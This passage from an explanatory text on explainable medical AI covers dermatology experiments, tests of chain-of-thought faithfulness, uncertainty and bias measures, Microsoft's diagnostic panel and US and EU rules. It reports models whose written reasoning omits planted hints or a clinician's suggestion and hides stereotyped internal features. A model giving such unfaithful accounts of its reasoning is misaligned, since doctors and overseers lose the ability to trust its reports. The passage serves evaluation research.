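Patients can also ask a language model about a mole or a rash, but they have less knowledge for judging its reasons. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, asked 623 lay people to distinguish melanomas from harmless moles in 12 photographs. An image-reading network was right about 10 photographs and wrong about two. Different groups saw the network's prediction alone, or with a heat map, similar images or written reasons from a language model. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points.

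| Explanation | Network right | Network wrong | All 12 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written reasons | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Written reasons had the best overall result because the network was usually right. If people responded the same way to a less accurate network, written reasons would lose their advantage over a bare prediction once the network's accuracy fell below about 58%.

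In a second experiment, 153 primary care physicians named the skin disease in a photograph, choosing from hundreds of possibilities. Without help, their first diagnosis was correct 11.5% of the time. A prediction alone raised this by about 26 percentage points and written reasons by about 18, but the difference was not statistically significant. This is the study mentioned earlier in which clinicians did best without an explanation.

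Wrong predictions hardly lowered the physicians' accuracy, which Xu and colleagues attribute to the physicians' expertise. Medical students relied on the AI more in the same task, which supports that view. But the physicians were so rarely right on their own that they had few correct answers to lose, so the experiment could not have detected much harm.

Physicians' confidence matched their accuracy better when the AI gave written reasons. But when physicians saw the AI's advice before making their own diagnosis, the share who were right only when the AI was right rose most with written reasons, by 19 points.

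### Testing whether the reasoning is faithful

In the dermatology experiments, one network made the predictions, and a language model received each answer and wrote reasons for it. When the network mistook a harmless mole for melanoma, the language model described the mole's asymmetry as a sign of cancer. The explanation could be plausible, but it could not show how the network had reached its answer.

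A chain of thought comes from the same model as the answer, so it is more likely to be faithful. The words a model writes become part of the input for the words that follow, and can therefore affect the result. Lack and colleagues explain that the practical purpose of a chain of thought is to give the model more room for computation. The chain of thought may still leave out something that influenced the answer. Many products also show only a summary of it, sometimes written by a smaller model.

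Researchers commonly test faithfulness by asking a model the same question twice, first normally and then with an added hint, such as a note that a professor favours option C. If the answer changes to C, the hint probably caused the change, and a faithful chain of thought should mention it. For example, if the hint changes the answers to 200 questions and the reasoning mentions it in 50 of them, the model has disclosed the hint 25% of the time. In the other 150 cases, a reader would see only a medical argument for the hinted answer.

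Researchers at Anthropic used this method in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), with general rather than clinical questions. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. Both models are now old. The test checks only whether a model mentions the planted hint, so a model could disclose every hint and still leave out other influences.

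Doctors add similar clues in ordinary practice. Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Clinical Dermatology?*, tested five models on hospital consultations, in which a referring clinician sends photographs and a note to a dermatologist. When the note suggested diagnoses, GPT-4.1 included the right one among its top three in 47% of cases, compared with 32% for other notes. But of the cases GPT-4.1 had got right from the photographs alone, it got 23% wrong when a note with suggestions was added. Unless the chain of thought mentioned the referring clinician's suggestion, the dermatologist would not know that the AI's answer was not an independent opinion.

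Researchers can also insert a mistake halfway through a chain of thought. If the final answer stays the same, it probably did not depend on that step. They can apply the deletion test described earlier to the symptoms that the reasoning cites. Medical results from such tests are discouraging. The 2026 study of clinical language models described at the start found that fewer than one in five of the symptoms the models cited had driven the answer.

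A related experiment tested whether models reason through medical questions or recognise familiar answers. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) replaced the correct option in multiple-choice questions with "None of the other answers". The reasoning needed to reject the wrong options stayed the same, but all six models' accuracy fell, by about 9 to 38 percentage points.

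Checking the text for factual errors cannot replace these tests. Dermatologists who reviewed the open models in the hospital study rated the reasoning of the two best models highly for factual accuracy, whether or not the diagnosis was right. Specificity was a much better indicator of a correct diagnosis. One of the models, MedGemma, scored above 4 for specificity when it was right and just over 1 when it was wrong. Lay people may instead take vague text as a sign that the diagnosis is right. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that the non-experts in the melanoma experiment found vague or generic explanations more convincing.

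A model can also give a correct diagnosis with a description that does not fit it. *Adapting Large Language Models to Mitigate Skin Tone Biases in Clinical Dermatology* (Nijjer, Bui and colleagues, 2025) reports a small test of the dermatology model SkinGPT-4. In one case, the model identified the condition but described the picture as a large pink bruise from a fall. A doctor who relied on that description would have had good reason to reject the correct diagnosis.

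Lack and colleagues conclude that people should stop asking models to give users reasons for their outputs, because human-sounding reasoning encourages people to defer to a system that may not work the way its reasoning suggests. They accept that a chain of thought can make answers more accurate, so on their view a hospital could let the model reason and show the doctor only the result. The radiology experiment did not test this arrangement, which would have separated the benefit of better answers from the benefit of reading the reasons.

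### Stated confidence and repeated answers

A language model that answers in free text does not assign probabilities to a fixed list of diagnoses. The simplest way to estimate its uncertainty is to ask, for example, "How sure are you, from 0 to 100%?" The model generates this number the same way as the rest of its answer, so the number may be poorly calibrated.

The order of a list has the same weakness. In the radiology experiment, GPT-4 ranked five diagnoses for each patient without calculating a probability for any of them. The correct diagnosis came first for 13 of the 20 patients and second for three, and the third, fourth and fifth diagnoses were never right. Every list still had five entries, whereas conformal prediction sets shrink when the model is more certain.

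Another approach is to ask the same question many times, with a setting that lets the wording vary, and measure how well the answers agree. The software has to group answers by meaning, because "pulmonary embolism" and "a blood clot in the lung" are the same diagnosis. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, summarise the disagreement with the formula

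H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

where pₖ is the share of answers with meaning k. Suppose a model answers ten times about two patients.

| Patient | Clot in the lung | Pneumonia | Heart failure | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1.03 |

The maximum for three answers is 1.10, reached when all three are equally common, so the model's answers about patient B are split almost evenly. A doctor might order a scan for B before starting treatment. The method takes ten times as much computing as a single answer and, like an ensemble of networks, can't detect a mistake that is repeated every time.

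In *Large language model uncertainty proxies*, Savage, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared these approaches on medical questions. Agreement across repeated answers distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than the models' stated confidence, which was consistently too high. But the version of the agreement measure that did this best was poorly calibrated, so a hospital could not read its values directly as probabilities.

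### Changing only the patient's demographic details

Researchers can test a language model for discrimination by writing a case description, making copies that differ only in the patient's race, sex, income or housing, and comparing the model's recommendations. Because the medical facts are identical, a consistent difference must come from the edited detail. Comparing a model's errors across groups of real patients, as in the X-ray studies, cannot separate the effect of a label from the effects of differences in illness or image quality.

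A language model may answer the same question differently twice, so comparing one pair of answers shows little about whether it discriminates. Suppose it recommends a CT scan in 70 of 100 runs for a rich patient and in 58 of 100 for a poor patient who is otherwise identical. The 12-point gap has a margin of error of about 13 points, so chance could explain it. With 1,000 runs for each patient, the margin falls to about 4 points.

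Omar, Soffer and colleagues (2025) applied the method on a large scale in *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models*. They gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions, and collected more than 1.7 million outputs. The models recommended CT and MRI scans more often for patients labelled high-income, and often suggested only basic tests, or none, for those labelled low- or middle-income. The models also recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments more often for patients labelled Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. For some LGBTQIA+ groups, they recommended mental health assessments six to seven times as often as physicians considered appropriate.

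A difference can be medically justified, because a patient's sex or ancestry can change the probability of a disease. Omar and colleagues therefore compared each model's answers with physicians' judgements as well as with its answers to an unlabelled version of each case. Somebody still has to decide which differences are justified. The test also covers only the details that researchers think to change, so a model could pass even if it responded to a patient's name or way of speaking.

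Written reasons are unlikely to reveal this kind of bias. Even if income affects the choice of scan, the chain of thought can cite the pain and the blood test, which appear in both versions of the case. A reader who sees only one version would have nothing to compare it with.

Photographs are harder to edit in this way, because changing someone's skin tone may also change how a disease looks. Xu and colleagues instead trained their image networks to perform about equally on light and dark skin and measured the effect on users. Among lay people, the gap in accuracy between light and dark skin fell from 3.3 to 1.7 percentage points. The improvement came from the network's training, since people who saw no explanation used the same network.

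### Microsoft's diagnostic panel

The strongest published diagnostic results come from systems that ask questions and order tests instead of receiving the whole case at once. Microsoft's MAI-DxO starts with a short description of the complaint. Several copies of a language model then play different roles on a panel of doctors. They propose diagnoses, challenge each other, and weigh the cost of each test before ordering it.

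Microsoft published its results in *Science* in October 2026. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* gives the following figures for correct diagnoses.

| Cases | MAI-DxO | Generalist physicians |
|---|---|---|
| 304 complex cases from the New England Journal of Medicine | 83.2% | 36.1% |
| 325 emergency department cases | 80.3% | 46.8% |

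The physicians could look things up but worked alone. Such complex cases would normally go to specialists or teams, but neither took part, according to UA.News' *Microsoft AI diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation*.

Most of the accuracy came from the underlying model. GPT-5 with a short, simple prompt solved 78.9% of the complex cases. The panel added about four points and cut the estimated cost of a case by about $3,000, from $8,400. It did not significantly improve results on the emergency cases. With GPT-5.5, according to Inc. Russia, the panel raised accuracy on the complex cases from 72% to almost 87%, but again made no difference on the emergency cases. The study did not include models newer than GPT-5.5, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, as SMARTmania's *AI Microsoftu porazila lékaře, jenže skutečného pacienta ještě neviděla* notes.

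Microsoft AI's earlier account, *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, lists transparency among the advantages of coordinating models this way. The panel's debate leaves a record that a person can read, but a language model writes that record, so the doubts about faithfulness apply to it too. The study compared physicians with the system but did not have them use it, so it did not show whether reading the debate would help a doctor catch a wrong diagnosis.

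The simulation also left out much of medical care. Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* explains that another AI answered the system's questions and could make up a finding when the patient's record contained none. A real patient may forget a symptom, misunderstand the question or look much sicker than the written description suggests. The emergency cases were all patients whom the hospital had admitted and eventually diagnosed, so the test could not measure how often the system would wrongly diagnose a serious disease in someone who should have gone home.

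Errors in the reference diagnoses also cast doubt on the scores. Clinicians reviewed 71 of the emergency records and corrected 13 of the diagnoses, or 18%. If the unreviewed records contained errors at the same rate, a system that was always right would score only about 82% on them. Small differences between systems that score around 80% would then be weak evidence that one is better than another.

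In the hospital skin study, GPT-4.1 included the right diagnosis among its top three for 42% of images in a curated public dataset, but only 25% of hospital cases when given photographs alone. Adding the referring clinician's notes raised the hospital figure to 39%. The drop may not be the same size for the models in Microsoft's study, which are much stronger than GPT-4.1, but newer models will also be given poorly lit photographs and incomplete notes.

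Researchers have started to test these systems with real patients. Inc. Russia reports that in a study published in *The Lancet* in October 2026, Google's AMIE took part in urgent-care visits while doctors watched. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Consenting patients will use MAI-DxO alongside their normal care, and researchers will compare its recommendations with the doctors' decisions. Neither the *Science* study nor a comparison of recommendations can show whether patients recover better.

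### Reading a model's internal representations

If written reasons can leave out what drove an answer, researchers can look for it in the model's internal numbers instead. A single number is hard to interpret because it usually plays a part in many unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to separate the concepts. It takes the vector x of internal numbers at one point in the model and computes a much longer list of features f, then uses them to rebuild the original:

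f = max(0, Wx + b)

x̂ = Vf + c

Training adjusts the weights W and V and the offsets b and c to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises active features, with a strength set by λ. A vector of 1,000 numbers might become a list of 20,000 features, of which only 50 are above zero for a given input. Researchers then name a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most. If those inputs are all X-rays with a pacemaker, the feature probably represents pacemakers. With TCAV, the user instead names a concept first and then looks for it in the network.

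In *An X-Ray Is Worth 15 Features*, Abdulaal, Fry and colleagues (2024) trained a sparse autoencoder to extract features from an image network's internal activations. A language model then described each feature, based on radiologists' reports for the X-rays that activated it. For a new X-ray, the software combined the descriptions of the active features into a radiology report. On radiology measures, these reports were competitive with those from systems that needed far more computing power. Each statement in a report can be traced to a feature, although the feature's description may be wrong or incomplete.

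In *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) looked for racial bias in Google's Gemma 2 language models. They found a feature that became active on phrases such as "African American" but also on words such as "incarceration". To test whether the feature affected predictions, they artificially increased its activation, and the model then gave a higher probability that a patient would become belligerent. A chain of thought could easily have left out the stereotype that this feature revealed.

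Correcting the bias was harder. Turning the feature down helped in simple tests but worked less well on realistic clinical tasks. A model may represent race in several features, or in the part of x that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct, so suppressing one feature may not remove the information. Researchers also need access to a model's internal numbers, which the makers of the most capable commercial models do not give to hospitals.

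## What US and EU law requires a medical AI to explain

Hospitals cannot inspect the internal numbers of most commercial models, so what they know about an AI tool depends largely on what the law requires its maker to disclose. Neither US federal law nor EU law requires every medical AI to give reasons for each result. In the United States, software can stay outside medical device regulation if it meets four conditions, one of which is that clinicians can review the basis for its recommendations. In the EU, makers of high-risk systems will have to make them transparent enough for users to interpret the output, but for medical devices this duty starts only in August 2028.

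### How software stays out of US device regulation

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excluded some clinical decision support software from the legal definition of a medical device, so its makers don't need clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets this exemption, which applies only to software that meets four criteria.

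| Criterion | Example that passes | Example that fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It does not analyse medical images, signals or patterns | One blood glucose result | An X-ray, or readings from a continuous glucose monitor |
| 2. It works with medical information | Symptoms, test results, clinical guidelines | Data with no accepted relevance to the patient's care |
| 3. It supports a health professional's decision | A ranked list of treatments | A treatment directive, or advice sent to patients |
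| 4. The professional can independently review the basis for the recommendation | A guideline, with the patient's details matched to it | Undisclosed inputs, or a decision too urgent to review |

Chest X-ray detectors, biopsy readers and skin-image classifiers all analyse images. They are therefore devices, however good their explanations are.

For criterion 4, the FDA recommends that developers state the software's purpose, its intended users and patients, and the inputs it needs. They should describe in plain language how they built the algorithm, what data they used and how it performed in clinical studies, including any patient groups for which its performance is untested or highly variable. For each patient, the software should show the relevant details and flag missing or unexpected data. Developers can choose another approach if it still lets the professional review the basis for the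 software's recommendations.

These recommendations also apply to secret and complex software, and the guidance mentions AI techniques among the methods a developer might describe, so a black-box model is not automatically excluded. But general information is not enough. In one of the FDA's examples, a program suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinics and published the program's purpose and a summary of its performance. The FDA still classifies it as a device, because a doctor cannot see which inputs the program considered, how the training cases were distributed by factors such as breast density and ethnicity, or which variables most influenced the recommendation.

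A feature attribution could supply the missing list of variables. The guidance includes no test of whether the list is faithful to the model, so a developer might satisfy the FDA with a SHAP chart that few doctors could interpret correctly. Under the guidance, developers "may need" to test usability in some cases. A points score is a safer way to meet the criterion.

Criterion 4 mainly serves explanation. It also helps with safety and non-discrimination, because a doctor can check whether the developer tested the tool on similar patients. It requires much less on uncertainty, since a warning about a missing blood test does not give the doctor a calibrated probability.

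### Urgent decisions and single recommendations

The FDA does not consider software for critical, time-sensitive decisions to meet criterion 4, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations. Sepsis alarms, stroke alarms and software that predicts a cardiovascular event within 24 hours are therefore devices. Software that estimates a patient's longer-term risk may escape regulation.

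The agency reasons that automation bias increases when people have to act fast, but many clinicians in the JAMA trial followed biased advice even without that pressure.

The previous guidance, from 2022, was stricter. A program failed criterion 3 if it gave one specific recommendation or a risk score for a specific disease. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that critics, including the current chair of the Senate's health committee, thought the FDA was holding back innovation and had added conditions not in the statute.

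The FDA published its revision on 6 January 2026 without asking for public comment. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) calls this unusual for changes of this size. The agency now does not intend to enforce the device rules when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise meets the criteria. Its examples include software that recommends a particular antibiotic and software that names a single diagnosis when the alternatives are highly improbable. Under this policy, called enforcement discretion, the software may still legally be a device, and the FDA could reverse the policy without a new law.

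In the radiology experiment with GPT-4, doctors followed wrong advice more often when it came as a list of several options than when it came as a single option.

The FDA also relaxed criterion 2. Information can now count as medical information even if clinicians don't commonly discuss it, provided accepted sources support its relevance. The agency previously excluded urgent uses under criterion 3 and now considers them mainly under criterion 4. On 29 January it reissued the guidance to delete leftover references to urgency from its explanation of criterion 3. Sepsis alarms are devices under both versions of the guidance.

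### The criteria applied to an invented tool

Suppose a company sells a program for doctors who are discharging patients after a hip replacement. The program estimates a patient's risk of a blood clot over the next 90 days from their age, weight, past clots, medicines and one kidney test. It recommends either stopping blood thinners or continuing them for five weeks. The model is a set of boosted trees trained on data from 60,000 patients.

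The program uses ordinary medical information and leaves the decision to the doctor, who has time to consider it. If only one choice is appropriate for a patient, the FDA's new policy allows the program to recommend that choice alone. If both are reasonable, it should list both. The company also has to describe its training data and test results, and the screen should show which inputs mattered most and whether the kidney test is missing. The program would then probably not be regulated as a device, but small changes could make it subject to regulation again.

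| Change to the program | Why it would become a device |
|---|---|
| It also reads an ultrasound scan of the leg | It analyses a medical image |
| It uses a continuous pulse recording from a watch | It analyses a pattern |
| It estimates whether a breathless emergency patient has a clot now | The decision is urgent |
| It sends its advice to the patient | It is not meant for a health professional |
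| It conceals which inputs it used | The doctor cannot review the basis |

The company would not have to prove to the FDA that the unchanged program was accurate. Criterion 4 requires a description of the test results but sets no minimum, so a program with an AUC of 0.63 could qualify if its developer described the results properly. The exemption applies the fallback argument of Doshi-Velez and Kim, with a doctor's judgement of the reasons replacing official review. That judgement is a poor substitute if doctors cannot use the reasons to catch mistakes. Device regulation does not guarantee strong evidence either, since few cleared AI devices have a registered prospective trial.

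### A disclosure rule that ends in December 2026

A separate US rule, HTI-1, covers predictive tools supplied with certified health record software. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification programme, published the rule in January 2024. Hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes. Healthcare Finance News' *HHS finalizes interoperability, algorithm transparency final rule* reports that certified software supports care at more than 96% of US hospitals.

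Since January 2025, developers have had to give users 31 facts about each predictive tool. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), these cover who built and paid for the tool, its intended use and known risks, the data it learned from, how well it performs, and how the developer will maintain it. Developers must also manage the tool's risks. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) defines a predictive tool as any decision-support model that derives relationships from training or example data, which includes readable models as well as black boxes.

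HTI-1 mainly serves safety and non-discrimination. Developers only have to test a tool and write down what they know about it as a whole. They don't have to give reasons for a particular patient's score, so they can comply without any explanation method. If the rule had existed when Epic released its first sepsis model, a hospital could have asked how Epic defined sepsis when measuring the model's accuracy, and might have learned about the billing codes before installing the model.

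In December 2025 ONC proposed ending the duty. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* reports that the agency cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's policy of deregulating AI. The American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the requirements, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*.

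ONC published the final rule, HTI-5, on 28 October 2026. The agency dropped many of its other proposed cuts but removed all 31 disclosure requirements and the duty to manage risks. These changes take effect on 28 December 2026, according to Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026). The disclosure duty applies until then, after which hospitals that want the same information will have to negotiate for it. National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* notes that customer contracts, FDA requirements and non-discrimination laws may still bind developers.

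The lack of demonstrated clinical utility is a weaker objection than it seems. The 31 facts may have little effect at the bedside, because a nurse answering an alarm has no time to read them. They are more useful to the committee that decides whether to buy the tool, and the effect of a better purchase is hard to measure.

### The AI Act and medical devices

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets its main requirements for high-risk systems. AI in a medical device generally counts as high-risk if device law requires an outside body to assess the product, as it does for most diagnostic software. The table lists the articles most relevant to the four goals.

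| Article | What it requires | Goal | Can current techniques satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Checks for harmful or discriminatory bias in the data | Non-discrimination | Yes, for groups with enough data |
| 13 | Enough transparency for users to interpret the output, and instructions stating accuracy and limits | Explanation, safety, non-discrimination | The instructions, yes; reliable reasons for one black-box result, often not |
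| 14 | Effective human oversight, including awareness of automation bias and the power to override the system | Safety | An override, yes; reliable detection of bad advice, no |
| 15 | Appropriate and consistent accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Safety | Yes, with external validation and monitoring |
| 86 | An explanation of the AI's role in certain decisions and of their main elements | Explanation | Partly |

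What a system must provide to comply with Article 13 depends on what it means to interpret an output. If a doctor only has to know what a score of 40% means and for which patients it is reliable, calibration and good instructions are enough. Heat maps and Shapley values are too unreliable to comply if the doctor also has to know why the network gave this patient 40%. The Act does not prescribe an explanation method or a test of faithfulness. It also does not explicitly require a probability or range for each result, so quantified uncertainty is the goal it covers least.

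Article 10 does not settle which measure of fairness a developer should use when two conflict. Checking for bias requires sensitive data, such as ethnicity, which EU privacy law restricts. Providers of high-risk systems already had permission to process such data, and the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, extends it to organisations that use these systems, such as hospitals. The permission covers only processing that is strictly necessary to find and correct bias.

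Article 86 is the closest the Act comes to a personal right to an explanation, but it does not cover most medical devices. It applies to decisions with significant adverse effects that rely on systems in a separate list, Annex III, which includes emergency triage of patients and software that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for healthcare services. A patient denied a service because of such software could ask for an explanation, but a patient whose biopsy an AI misread would normally have no such right under this article. EU data protection law gives people another right over decisions made without human involvement, though it seldom applies when a doctor makes the final decision.

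### The 2026 amendment

The amendment appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026) and entered into force three days later. The EU postponed the high-risk duties because technical standards and national assessment arrangements were behind schedule. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, including medical devices, according to a European Parliament summary. The duties for products had been due in August 2027.

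Medical device makers complained that they had to satisfy two overlapping laws, the AI Act and device law. Machinery makers won a full exemption from direct application of the AI Act, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus provisional deal announced*, but medical devices remain under both laws. The European Parliament and Council instead empowered the European Commission to limit particular AI Act duties where device law provides equivalent protection. The Commission must do this through delegated acts, which are detailed rules that supplement a law. Each act must specify the products, duties and conditions, and must not lower the level of protection.

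For example, device law already requires manufacturers to evaluate their products clinically, so the Commission might conclude that this covers part of the accuracy duty in Article 15. An equivalent for the duty to help users guard against automation bias would be harder to find.

The amendment also narrows the term "safety component", which helps determine whether AI inside a larger product is high-risk. A component intended only for convenience or efficiency no longer counts as one. This will probably matter more for software that speeds up work on a scanner than for software that makes a diagnosis.

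### Arguments about a legal duty to explain

Patients have the clearest claim to reasons when someone refuses them care, because they cannot contest the decision without knowing its grounds. Article 86 covers eligibility and triage but not ordinary diagnosis. This scope is close to the exception Babic and colleagues make for rationing. Holm's breast cancer example supports a wider duty, although the doctor in that example could give the patient many reasons from medical evidence without knowing how the AI works.

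Another argument for a duty is that sellers know far more about their products than buyers do. A large university hospital may be able to demand a model's test results or run its own validation, but a small rural hospital may not. ONC expects the market to supply what customers want, but hundreds of hospitals bought Epic's first sepsis model while its workings were secret.

Opponents of requiring interpretable models point to cost and to the risk of keeping useful tools from patients. Under such a rule, hospitals might lose image-reading systems that have no equally accurate interpretable version. Rudin's proposal avoids much of this problem by banning a black box only where an interpretable model performs as well.

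A duty to explain can also lead developers to make explanations more convincing rather than more accurate, because it is easy to check that a product displays reasons but hard to check that they are the real ones. The insulin researchers did something similar, with good intentions, when they revised the explanations but not the dosing model. A court might also blame a doctor for following bad advice if the screen showed the basis for it, even though experiments suggest that many doctors would have made the same mistake.

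These objections apply mainly to a duty to give reasons for each result. A duty to disclose facts about a tool is easier to enforce because outsiders can check them. If a developer states that its software detects 85% of cancers in women under 50, a regulator can test that figure on new patients. The available tests of faithfulness are too limited to check a paragraph of reasons about one patient's scan in the same way.
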